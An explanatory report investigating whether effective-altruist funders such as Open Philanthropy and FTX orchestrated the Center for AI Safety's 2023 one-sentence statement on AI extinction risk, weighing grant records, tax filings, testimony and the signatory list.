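# Did effective-altruist funders orchestrate the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk?

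## What is the claim, and who has made it?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence with no supporting argument: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed it. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called them a "historic coalition of AI experts" and reported that CAIS had verified signatories by email or through personal contact.

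Some critics argue that money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, supported the statement, and that most of it came from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. They say the signatures reflect the reach of that money more than the opinion of the AI field.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with Oliver Zhang and directs it. CAIS does research on AI safety, tries to bring more people into the field, and campaigns. On the page that carries its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS gives two reasons for publishing it. It says that people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared them. The second reason makes the critics' charge serious, because the value of a statement meant to show who believes something depends on how those people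 came to believe it.

Effective altruism (EA) asks its followers to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it in the early 2010s, and for years it was best known for fighting global poverty. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes how some members moved towards "longtermism", the view that preventing pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI from ending humanity's future should come before more immediate causes. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 badly damaged the movement's reputation. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

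Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gives away money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple launched it in 2011, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It supports many causes but has long been the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

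### Three claims in one

The charge usually comes as a single accusation, but it contains at least three claims, and they need different proof.

The funding claim is that EA funders paid for most of CAIS's work. Grant databases and tax filings can nearly settle it by showing what share of CAIS's income came from those funders. Money that arrived after May 2023, however, cannot have paid for the statement.

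The claim that effective-altruist funders directed the statement means that they commissioned, planned or steered it. A grant alone does not establish this unless its terms mention the statement, because funders often give general support, which pays for an organisation's work as a whole and lets its leaders choose the projects. Better evidence would be testimony from someone who took part, or a message in which a funder's employee proposed the statement, edited its wording or recruited signatories.

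The representation claim is that the signatures reflect an EA-funded network rather than independent expert opinion. Testing it requires comparing the signatories with records of who took EA money or worked for EA organisations, and then finding out what researchers who did not sign believe. A subtler version, which is harder to check, is that funders changed the pool of experts before the statement was circulated, by paying for fellowships, courses and research posts over many years.

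None of these claims implies the others. Open Philanthropy could have fully funded CAIS without knowing about the statement before it was published. A funder could also have drafted the statement and still collected signatures from people who had no obligation to the funder. "Orchestrated" means that funders directed the effort, which critics of the statement assert outright less often than the other two claims.

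### What the critics wrote

Much of the later criticism relies on reporting in Politico. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is mostly about congressional staff. Through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given over $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation and, since 2019, close to $100 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University.

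Politico's long article gives the statement only a few lines. It reported that EA's adherents include key figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and that "some of those individuals" signed the May letter. It also reported that CAIS, which organised the letter, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022. The passage doesn't describe any role for Open Philanthropy in the letter, or give the proportion of EA adherents among the hundreds of signatories.

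The suggestion that funders orchestrated the statement comes from the surrounding material in Bordelon's Politico reporting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described a playbook of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network "so homogenous in their ideology". Both were talking about policy in Washington. Bordelon also listed ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies whose leaders signed: a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer on Anthropic's board. Those ties might give someone a motive to promote the statement and are a fair reason to investigate further, but they are not evidence that anyone acted on that motive.

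In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIS and the similarly named Center for AI Policy had each registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. He named Open Philanthropy as one of their funders, along with Lightspeed Grants, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Critics told him that talk of apocalypse raised barriers for smaller firms and drew attention away from job losses and discrimination. The lobbying began months after the statement, so it cannot explain how the statement came about, though CAIS may well have used the signatures once it had lobbyists.

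Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, has pressed the charge longer and harder than anyone else. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt in December 2023, she wrote that CAIS "initiated" the letter and that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of CAIS's funds. She presented these facts as part of "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" (x-risk means existential risk) that EA organisations had built with half a billion dollars since 2014. She added up grants from public databases and the funders' own websites, which is a reasonable way to establish who paid but cannot show who decided what. Like Bordelon, she attributed the letter itself to CAIS rather than to its funders.

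Weiss-Blatt's wording on CAIS's finances became more cautious within months. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a primer against alarmist rhetoric, described Open Philanthropy as the centre's "primary funder in 2022" and gave no percentage. Her total for the field, however, rose from half a billion dollars to $1.6 billion by the end of 2024, when she called the movement "top-down" in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*. More than half of that increase is a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute. The larger total adds nothing to the case about CAIS, because that institute published a different open letter, the March 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training.

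The 2024 primer also contains the fullest version of the representation claim. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist then at Princeton, who said that work on existential risk had been "very strategically funded", and they argue that interest in it did not arise organically. They also cite interviews that Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec conducted with early signatories of the pause letter. Most of those interviewees did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". This is good evidence that a famous name under an open letter may mean less than readers assume, but it applies only partly to the CAIS statement. The pause letter was long and made several demands, so people could sign it to support one and ignore the rest. The CAIS statement was a single sentence,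 and a signatory could hardly overlook the word "extinction", although someone who thought the risk small might still have agreed that reducing it was worthwhile.

Weiss-Blatt also describes a rival explanation, which often gets confused with the one about EA. In her newsletter she distinguished "Panic-as-a-Business", her name for what EA organisations do, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise their products by calling them dangerously powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the second kind of accusation on the day the statement came out, calling it a "media stunt" that made the firms' technology look more powerful than it was. If Bender is right, the executives who signed had their own commercial reasons and didn't need a foundation to prompt them.

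Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make another argument, which concerns ideology more than grants. Both published it before the statement existed. Torres wrote in Current Affairs in 2021 about the "dangerous ideas" of longtermism and existential risk, and Gebru wrote in Wired in November 2022 that EA was pushing a "dangerous brand" of AI safety. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite both essays. Gebru and Torres object to a set of beliefs that ranks remote catastrophes above harms to people now alive. Money matters to their argument as one way those beliefs spread. Someone who accepts this criticism would object to the statement even if unpaid volunteers had written it, so evidence about CAIS's finances would settle little for them.

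Weiss-Blatt has herself moved some way towards this position. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she used old forum posts to argue that EA's leaders recruited people with appeals about poverty while caring most about AI from the start. Several of the posts are damaging because they show that some prominent members considered concealment as a recruitment tactic. In one from 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI-risk charities, advised being "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". But the posts predate the statement by years and have no bearing on who wrote it. Concealment also fits poorly with a statement that put the word "extinction" in front of the world's press.

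### How the charge spread

The accusation has become bigger and less exact as others have retold it. Four days after Politico's article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed it to Fortune's readers. The New American, a conservative magazine, also summarised it, but put the grant to CAIS at "$5.2 billion", a thousand times the sum in Politico. Weiss-Blatt's own count at the end of 2023 put EA's total spending on AI risk over nearly a decade at about a tenth of that. The New American also listed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as signatories, whereas Politico had referred to individuals who worked there.

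A December 2025 blog essay, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, went beyond its source in another way. It called the statement CAIS's "lobbying tool" and cited Bordelon's report, which covers lobbying spending from the autumn after the statement appeared. The essay argues more convincingly that such a short statement commits nobody to a date, a mechanism or a policy, which makes it easy to sign and easy for a company to use for its own purposes.

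In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks pointed to more than $1 billion from a few donors, and to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, and Sacks offered no evidence tying it to grants. His argument, as Roytburg describes it, was about public opinion as a whole and did not mention the 2023 statement.

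The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, widened the charge again in 2026. The summary of its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of EA donors and people around Anthropic that has deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, with $611 million of political giving. The group's press release described the $5.9 billion as about $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which is roughly ten times the political giving in the summary. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a critical reading of the report, found that it largely concerns the political spending of Anthropic and its circle. By either description, the report is about money in American politics in the mid-2020s, and its summary doesn't explain how CAIS came to publish its one-sentence statement in 2023.

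### Replies to the general charge

Open Philanthropy has answered the accusation about its influence more than once, but in these exchanges it gave no specific account of the statement. Mike Levine, its spokesman in 2023, told Politico that the group took no active part in screening, training or placing the Horizon fellows. He was denying that it directed the fellowship, and his denial went no further than that. He added that it funded many people in AI policy who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks", and he rejected the idea that financial interest drove the funders or their grantees. Two years later another spokesperson told Roytburg that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of them. This reply defended the grants, whose existence Sacks had not disputed.

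Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known blog about EA, disputed the inference, telling Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field supports him, since it shows hundreds of separate organisations, which can share vocabulary and donors without anyone coordinating them. Adelstein also observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears that the donors pay to publicise. This counts against Sacks's theory of public opinion but doesn't bear on the statement, since its signatories did name extinction.

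He also argued that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is right, and it means that naming the statement's patrons does not refute it. But the argument answers the representation claim less well. CAIS presented the signatures as a reason to take the risk seriously, so readers have good reason to ask how many signatories reached that view without help from the same few donors.

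## How much of the Center for AI Safety's money came from effective-altruist funders?

Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS four grants between November 2022 and October 2023, three of them before the statement. Open Philanthropy's staff choose and recommend the grants, but most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The first grant appears in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* and *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* confirm the dates and amounts of the third and fourth.

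| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes | $6,593,000 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | $10,618,729 |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant | $12,485,288 |

By the time CAIS published the statement, Open Philanthropy had awarded it $10.6 million, about twice the figure in Politico, which counted only the first grant. Only the February grant was for named projects. Open Philanthropy intended it to fund philosophers studying AI safety, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI models withstand inputs designed to make them fail) and prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

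### The FTX gift

CAIS had another large donor in its first year, the exchange FTX. In October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt exchange asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena CAIS about donations. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that, according to their motion, FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. Other accounts attribute the money to the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's grantmaking arm. Nover's news digest *Hard Numbers* gave the same sum and linked it to Bankman-Fried's effective altruism.

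CAIS's tax return for 2022 fits that figure closely. American charities file a yearly return called Form 990, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names, so outsiders have to compare a charity's income with what its funders report. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* gives figures from the return, which show income of $6,660,060, nearly all from contributions. FTX's $6.5 million would make up 98% of that income.

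The amount CAIS reported cannot include both this and Open Philanthropy's November grant, which together come to $11.66 million, about $5 million more. CAIS also listed no grants receivable (money promised but not yet paid). Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from funders' tax filings, shows that Good Ventures recorded both the $5,160,000 and the $4,025,729 in 2023. This explains the discrepancy, because Open Philanthropy had awarded the first grant the year before.

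FTX paid for almost all of CAIS's first year. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "primary funder in 2022", because FTX both awarded and paid CAIS more than Open Philanthropy did.

CAIS had spent only $816,760 by the end of 2022 and still had $5.9 million in cash, so it could have paid for a website and emails to professors without Open Philanthropy's help. But it had reason to be careful with the cash, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and a bankrupt company's managers can sue to recover its gifts. Open Philanthropy awarded its first grant to CAIS that same month. It may have wanted to replace money that CAIS could no longer count on, though it didn't mention FTX in its public description of the grant.

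FTX's deadline for suing recipients passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That does not show whether CAIS returned any of the money by agreement.

### Testing the 90% figure

Weiss-Blatt put Open Philanthropy's share at over 90% in December 2023, but she could not have calculated it from complete tax returns. The tax authority had received CAIS's 2022 return only in mid-November, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, and the 2023 accounting year had not ended.

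CAIS's 2023 income was about $16.1 million, according to a secondary summary of its later return. That figure is rounded and less well documented than the one for 2022, but it is good enough to test a claim of 90%. CAIS's income for 2022 and 2023 combined was about $22.76 million, and Open Philanthropy's four awards make up 55% of that. To reach 90%, Open Philanthropy would have had to give about $20.5 million, $8 million more than it did.

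The share changes a good deal with the choice of year and of what to count:

| What is counted | Open Philanthropy's money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 income | At most $158,500 | $6.66 million | At most 2% |
| 2023 income, with the two payments in Good Ventures' tax filings | $9.19 million | $16.1 million | 57% |
| 2023 income, with all four awards | $12.49 million | $16.1 million | 78% |
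| 2022 and 2023 income, with all four awards | $12.49 million | $22.76 million | 55% |
| The same two years without the FTX gift | $12.49 million | $16.26 million | 77% |
| Only the grants that Cause IQ itemises | $9.19 million | $10.09 million | 91% |

Someone who divided the November 2022 award by CAIS's 2022 income would also get 77%, but that income did not include the award.

Only the last row exceeds 90%, and its total covers just three grants itemised by Cause IQ rather than all of CAIS's income. Two are from Good Ventures, and one, of $909,000, is from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. The list omits the FTX gift and donations from individuals. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants but many other donors don't, so any count based on public grant lists will exaggerate Open Philanthropy's share. Weiss-Blatt may have made a similar calculation, but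 she could not have used this version of the list, because Cause IQ added a Good Ventures grant to it in July 2024.

Her figure is more accurate as an estimate of all the money from EA funders. Open Philanthropy's awards and the FTX gift total $18.99 million, or 83% of CAIS's income for the two years.

Jaan Tallinn's giving probably raises the share a little. He gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the grant to CAIS usually attributed to him, from late 2023, was $909,000. The Founders Pledge entry may well be the same money, listed under the charity that passed it on, but the only evidence for that is that the amounts match. Including it brings the share to 87%, though it came too late to pay for the statement.

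Some of the remaining income is hard to classify. Grantable lists $1,455,200 in 2023 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for donors who can stay anonymous. That is only $22,200 more than Open Philanthropy's February grant, which is missing from the payments listed under Good Ventures. The foundation's payment may include that grant, so adding the two together could count the same money twice.

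The funding claim depends mostly on the money CAIS had received or been promised by 30 May 2023. Open Philanthropy's first three awards and the FTX gift total $17.1 million. Even if all the other money CAIS took in during 2022 and 2023 had arrived before the statement, those two sources would account for 75% of the total. The true share was almost certainly higher, because some of the other money, including the exit grant, came later. The claim is therefore correct about EA funders as a group. It is much weaker for Open Philanthropy alone, which supplied between 47% and 62% of the money on the same assumptions.

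### What general support buys

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $10.6 million before the statement. Of that, $9.2 million was general support, which CAIS could spend on salaries, computing, rent or a public statement without asking for approval of each item.

A funder still has some power, because it can ask about plans before it awards a grant and can decline to give another. Open Philanthropy made two general support grants to CAIS within six months, so its staff had at least two occasions to look at what CAIS was doing. The second grant was for $4,025,729, an amount specific enough to suggest an itemised budget. If CAIS submitted one, Open Philanthropy may have known in outline what CAIS planned for 2023. An organisation that gets half its money from one donor also has good reason not to embarrass that donor. All of this could have discouraged CAIS from publishing something that Open Philanthropy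 strongly opposed, but it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy proposed the statement or worked on it.

In its entry for the November 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy said that CAIS "does technical research and field-building" (bringing more researchers into the subject). In its entry for the April 2023 grant, it described the work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". A critic could reasonably point out that Open Philanthropy added advocacy to its description of a grant made the month before CAIS released the extinction statement, its best-known piece of advocacy.

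The change matches what CAIS was doing. For 2022 it reported a workshop that drew over 140 papers, a competition with 1,200 submissions from 70 teams, and the start of its philosophy fellowship. It reported no payments to outside lobbyists that year. By the end of 2023 it was calling research, field-building and advocacy its "three pillars" in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). Open Philanthropy may simply have repeated CAIS's description of itself.

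The timing is also uncertain, because the entries give the date of each award but not when someone wrote the description. Open Philanthropy may have written the April entry after 30 May, when CAIS had just become famous for a public statement. If it wrote the entry in April, it knew then that it was paying for advocacy of some kind. Neither possibility shows that it knew about this project. CAIS's application for the April grant would be better evidence, especially if it listed a public statement among the plans for the year.

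The FTX money may have come with more conditions. At the end of 2022, CAIS classed all but $1,560 of its $5.84 million in net assets as subject to donor restrictions. Such restrictions can limit what a charity spends money on or only when it spends it, and the figures don't show which kind applied. Either way, FTX's money helped build the organisation that published the statement, but FTX was in no position to direct the statement itself. It had been bankrupt for six months when the statement appeared, and its new managers were trying to recover assets for creditors.

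### The exit grant

In October 2023, less than five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy made what it called an "exit grant" to CAIS. An exit grant gives the recipient time to find other donors while the funder withdraws. Open Philanthropy said the grant would cover about a year of operations and still listed advocacy as part of CAIS's work.

Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not say why it stopped funding CAIS. Politico published its investigation and FTX went to court over the donations in the same month, which could suggest a connection. Open Philanthropy might have disliked CAIS's turn to advocacy, worried about its own reputation, or thought that CAIS could now raise money elsewhere. Nothing in the grant records favours one of these explanations over the others.

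The exit is weak evidence that CAIS was not acting on Open Philanthropy's behalf in May. A funder that had planned such a successful publicity effort would have had good reason to keep paying the people who carried it out. But funders sometimes leave organisations they admire, and a funder could also have helped with the statement and then disliked the attention it brought.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have funded CAIS after the exit grant. That grant is the last of the related grants listed beside its November 2022 award, and Grantable lists no payment from Good Ventures in 2024. But Grantable's list is incomplete, because it omits the exit grant. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also advises outside donors on where to give, so it could have helped CAIS that way even if Good Ventures' money ended.

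Grantable records $2.3 million in grants to CAIS for 2024, a quarter of what Good Ventures recorded giving the year before. The largest was $1,050,540 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, again without the original donor's name. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward, meaning part of a grant it had received from another funder. Open Philanthropy may have been the original source, since it was a major donor to a think tank there, but Grantable doesn't identify the original grant. OpenAI's non-profit foundation gave $333,333 for safety research.

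CAIS set up a separate lobbying organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in 2023. The Action Fund's income rose from $718,870 that year to $3,577,153 in 2024, according to tax return figures published by Siviq, a site that profiles non-profits. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from EA funders. The Action Fund spent only $139,139 in all of 2023, so it can have contributed very little to the statement.

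## Who conceived the statement and gathered the signatures?

On 2 February 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he had "initiated" the 2023 statement (official transcript, *Evidence*, 2026). His account bears on whether funders directed the statement, because it traces the idea to a university researcher rather than a funder.

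Krueger was describing his own role nearly three years later. In 2023 he was an assistant professor at Cambridge, and a CBS News interview from soon after the release, *How concerned should we be about extinction from AI?*, introduced him only as one of the hundreds who had cosigned. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent out the following week, described the statement without mentioning him and said the center had written the text. The transcript gives Krueger's version a little support, because Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, testified straight after him and cited the same statement without questioning what Krueger had said about it.

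The two accounts are compatible if Krueger proposed that researchers make a joint statement about extinction, and CAIS then drafted the sentence and ran the project. It is unclear from Krueger's remark to the committee whether he also suggested some of the words. CAIS claimed the wording as an organisation and named no individual author. Hendrycks probably had the final say, judging by his role as director of CAIS and the way he explained the drafting choices to the press as decisions that "we" had made.

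Other descriptions of CAIS's role are looser. Two days after the signing became news, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that CAIS had "coordinated" the statement. Later that summer, VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* said that CAIS had "sponsored" it. The article's next sentence put Open Philanthropy's share of CAIS's funding at over 90%, months before Weiss-Blatt published the same figure. A reader could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy had sponsored the statement, which the article did not claim.

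### How the text travelled

The best contemporary account of how the signatures were gathered is a short passage in Kevin Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), published the day the statement was released. Roose reports that CAIS, or someone working with it, first showed the statement to a few prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The statement then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. By publication it had more than 350 signatures.

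Roose did not say who sent the text to Hinton or who circulated it at the companies. The organisers' academic connections could partly explain how it reached Hinton. Krueger had studied in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, and one of Hendrycks's doctoral supervisors was Dawn Song, a leading computer-security researcher at Berkeley. Bengio and Song both signed. With those contacts, Krueger and Hendrycks didn't need a foundation to introduce them to senior researchers.

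How the statement reached people at the companies is harder to reconstruct. A funder could most easily have helped at this step, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant and had an officer on Anthropic's board. Roose's account is consistent with either an employee forwarding an email to colleagues or a well-connected person asking a chief executive to sign.

People could submit their names through a form on CAIS's web page. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, which guarded against forgeries but could not show who had invited a signatory or how carefully the signatory had read the statement. Schneier wrote that he had "agreed to sign on", which suggests somebody asked him, but he didn't say who.

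### Why one sentence

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about which risks were most serious or what to do about them. He said CAIS had decided against proposing policies because a long list of them "dilutes the message".

He also wanted to correct what he called a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" worried about extinction. He said that many people had told him privately that they were worried, and that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Krueger similarly told the Canadian committee that for most of his career, extinction had been a taboo subject among AI researchers, who feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

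Two months earlier, the pause letter had drawn more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the CAIS statement, which did not commit them to stopping any AI training.

The brevity of the 22-word statement had a drawback, as Schneier's post shows. He signed because he thought AI belonged in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panic. He did not believe that AI threatened human extinction, and was surprised when newspapers reported that the signatories did. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote.

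All this was deliberate campaigning by CAIS, which chose wording that many people could accept and journalists could quote in full. But any organiser of an open letter might have the reasons Hendrycks gave, and they aren't evidence that a funder was behind the choice.

### The organisers and effective altruism

Hendrycks's connection with Open Philanthropy predates CAIS. In 2020, when he was a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy chose him as one of ten fellows from more than 380 applicants. It set aside about $2.3 million for the group over five years, an average of $230,000 each. The selectors looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of research.

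He had encountered effective altruism even earlier. *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, a critical forum post, cites a July 2023 Boston Globe article for the claim that the movement had influenced him since his first year at university. He also took part in the programme run by 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice. The post reports, citing a June 2024 Bloomberg newsletter, that Hendrycks denies being an effective altruist when journalists ask, and it argues that this denial is hard to reconcile with his history. But someone can accept a movement's advice and money without wanting to be identified with it, and EA's reputation after FTX gave people a reason to keep their distance whatever they believed. For the claim that EA funders directed the statement, how he describes himself matters less than his dealings with the funder, which are well documented.

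Open Philanthropy also funded Krueger, recommending $250,000 over four years for his machine-learning research at Cambridge. In a later grant notice, it dated that support to April 2021. If the payments ran to schedule, he was about halfway through the grant when the statement came out. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* also lists him among the researchers working on "truthful and honest AI".

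The man who says he initiated the statement and the man whose organisation published it had both received research funding from Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, an employee there, had investigated both awards, working with his colleague Catherine Olsson on the fellowship. These links are closer than the one in Politico's report, which mentioned only a grant to CAIS. However, the funding was for research and was awarded two or three years before the statement.

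### Looking for direction

To support the claim that a funder directed the statement, a critic would need evidence that the funder made a grant for it, or that the funder's staff worked on it or steered it in messages.

The grant descriptions provide no evidence that Open Philanthropy directed the statement. Those for its three awards to CAIS before May 2023 don't mention a public statement, and the only award for named projects, described in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, was for other work. General support could still have paid for the statement, so the descriptions make it less likely that Open Philanthropy directed it but don't rule that out.

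None of Krueger, CAIS, Roose or Schneier described anyone on Open Philanthropy's staff drafting the sentence or recruiting signatories. But none of them set out to list everyone who had helped, so they probably would not have mentioned a programme officer who forwarded the draft to a few friends.

Private correspondence would be the strongest evidence that funders directed the statement, but it is also the least likely to be public. Bordelon and Weiss-Blatt quoted no such message, though they had every reason to print one. Outsiders rarely see a foundation's emails, so that absence counts for less than the wording of the grants, but anyone who claims that funders directed the statement still needs evidence.

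Moskovitz, the main donor, signed the statement himself. His signature shows that he agreed with it and was willing to say so publicly. It doesn't show that he or his staff helped write it, any more than Schneier's signature shows that Schneier did.

Open Philanthropy's website hosts a copy of Roose's article as a press clipping about a grantee's success, so the copy doesn't show that the funder helped organize the statement. In its annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, published in March 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIS "made headlines across the globe", and linked the word "headlines" to the stored article. The link is preserved in Longterm Wiki's copy of the review.

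In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), listed the statement among several important developments of the year in which the organisation's funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role". He wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had "contributed to increased awareness" of the risks, but he called the statement CAIS's own and described CAIS as "one of our AI grantees". He was more specific about other successes on the list. For example, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had been a major supporter of the original campaign for a California farm-animal law and had helped to pay for the law's defence in court.

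Funders have reason to exaggerate their achievements in annual reviews, so the modest claim about CAIS carries some weight. But Berger also had a reason to be modest. Later in the same review he acknowledged that people had accused Open Philanthropy of "undue influence" over the AI debate, and a boast about having planned the statement would have proved them right. He publicly took pride in the statement five months after the October 2023 exit grant, which makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy dropped CAIS out of embarrassment over it.

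### Choosing people instead of giving orders

Critics can reply that a funder doesn't need to tell people what to do if it picks the right ones. If a foundation spends years finding researchers who already worry about extinction, and then funds their studies and organisations, some of them will eventually warn the public about it without being told to, so there would be no incriminating email.

Much of this fits what Open Philanthropy did. It began prioritising existential risks from AI in 2016, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Levine, its spokesman, said in the article that it took up these theoretical risks because they "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", so getting them more attention was part of the aim. The 2020 fellowship chose people partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects,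 then gave them a broad mandate to act as they thought best. Berger believed that without his organisation's work, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help when politicians became interested, and policymakers would have moved more slowly.

The argument is strongest for Hendrycks. An EA career programme and an Open Philanthropy fellowship supported him before he founded CAIS, and EA funders then paid for most of its work. Without this support he might still have become a successful researcher, but he probably would not have had an organisation with the staff, press office and time to collect hundreds of signatures by May 2023.

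It works less well for Krueger. He told the Canadian committee that he was already worried about extinction in 2012, when he first learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures. By his account, that was about four years before Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority and nine years before it funded his research. The grant cannot have given him the idea, though it may have helped him keep working on the problem.

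Choosing people is also an imprecise way to get a particular result. Berger pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grantees "disagree profoundly" about how likely catastrophe is and how to prevent it. He cited two papers by grantees. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found that current models did not increase the risk. A critic could fairly answer that both groups thought the danger worth studying, and that the money bought this shared assumption. But a shared assumption doesn't determine that a Cambridge professor will propose a joint statement in 2023, or that CAIS will reduce it to one sentence.

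"Orchestrated" normally means that someone arranged the parts to produce a planned result. The argument about like-minded grantees supports a weaker charge, that Open Philanthropy deliberately built up a field in which a statement like this was likely, and was pleased when one appeared. That is real influence, and calling CAIS "independent" without mentioning it would mislead. To establish orchestration, a critic would have to show that someone at the funder had this statement in mind before CAIS published it. On the available evidence, the word fits CAIS much better than its donors, because CAIS wrote the text to attract wide support and checked the names.

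## What does the list of signatories show?

The Center for AI Safety's page listed 376 names under the statement by the afternoon of 31 May 2023, the day after publication, according to an archived copy. The page gave a position for each signatory and labelled all but one as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The table groups the signatories by the position listed. Academics are people listed only at a university or research institute, including retired professors. People listed at both a university and a company have their own row.

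| Group | Signatories | Share of list | Labelled "AI Scientists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 256 | 68% | 100 |
| Company staff | 75 | 20% | 50 |
| University and company | 6 | 2% | 6 |
| Current and former officials | 6 | 2% | 0 |
| Non-profit staff and others | 33 | 9% | 5 |
| Total | 376 | | 161 |

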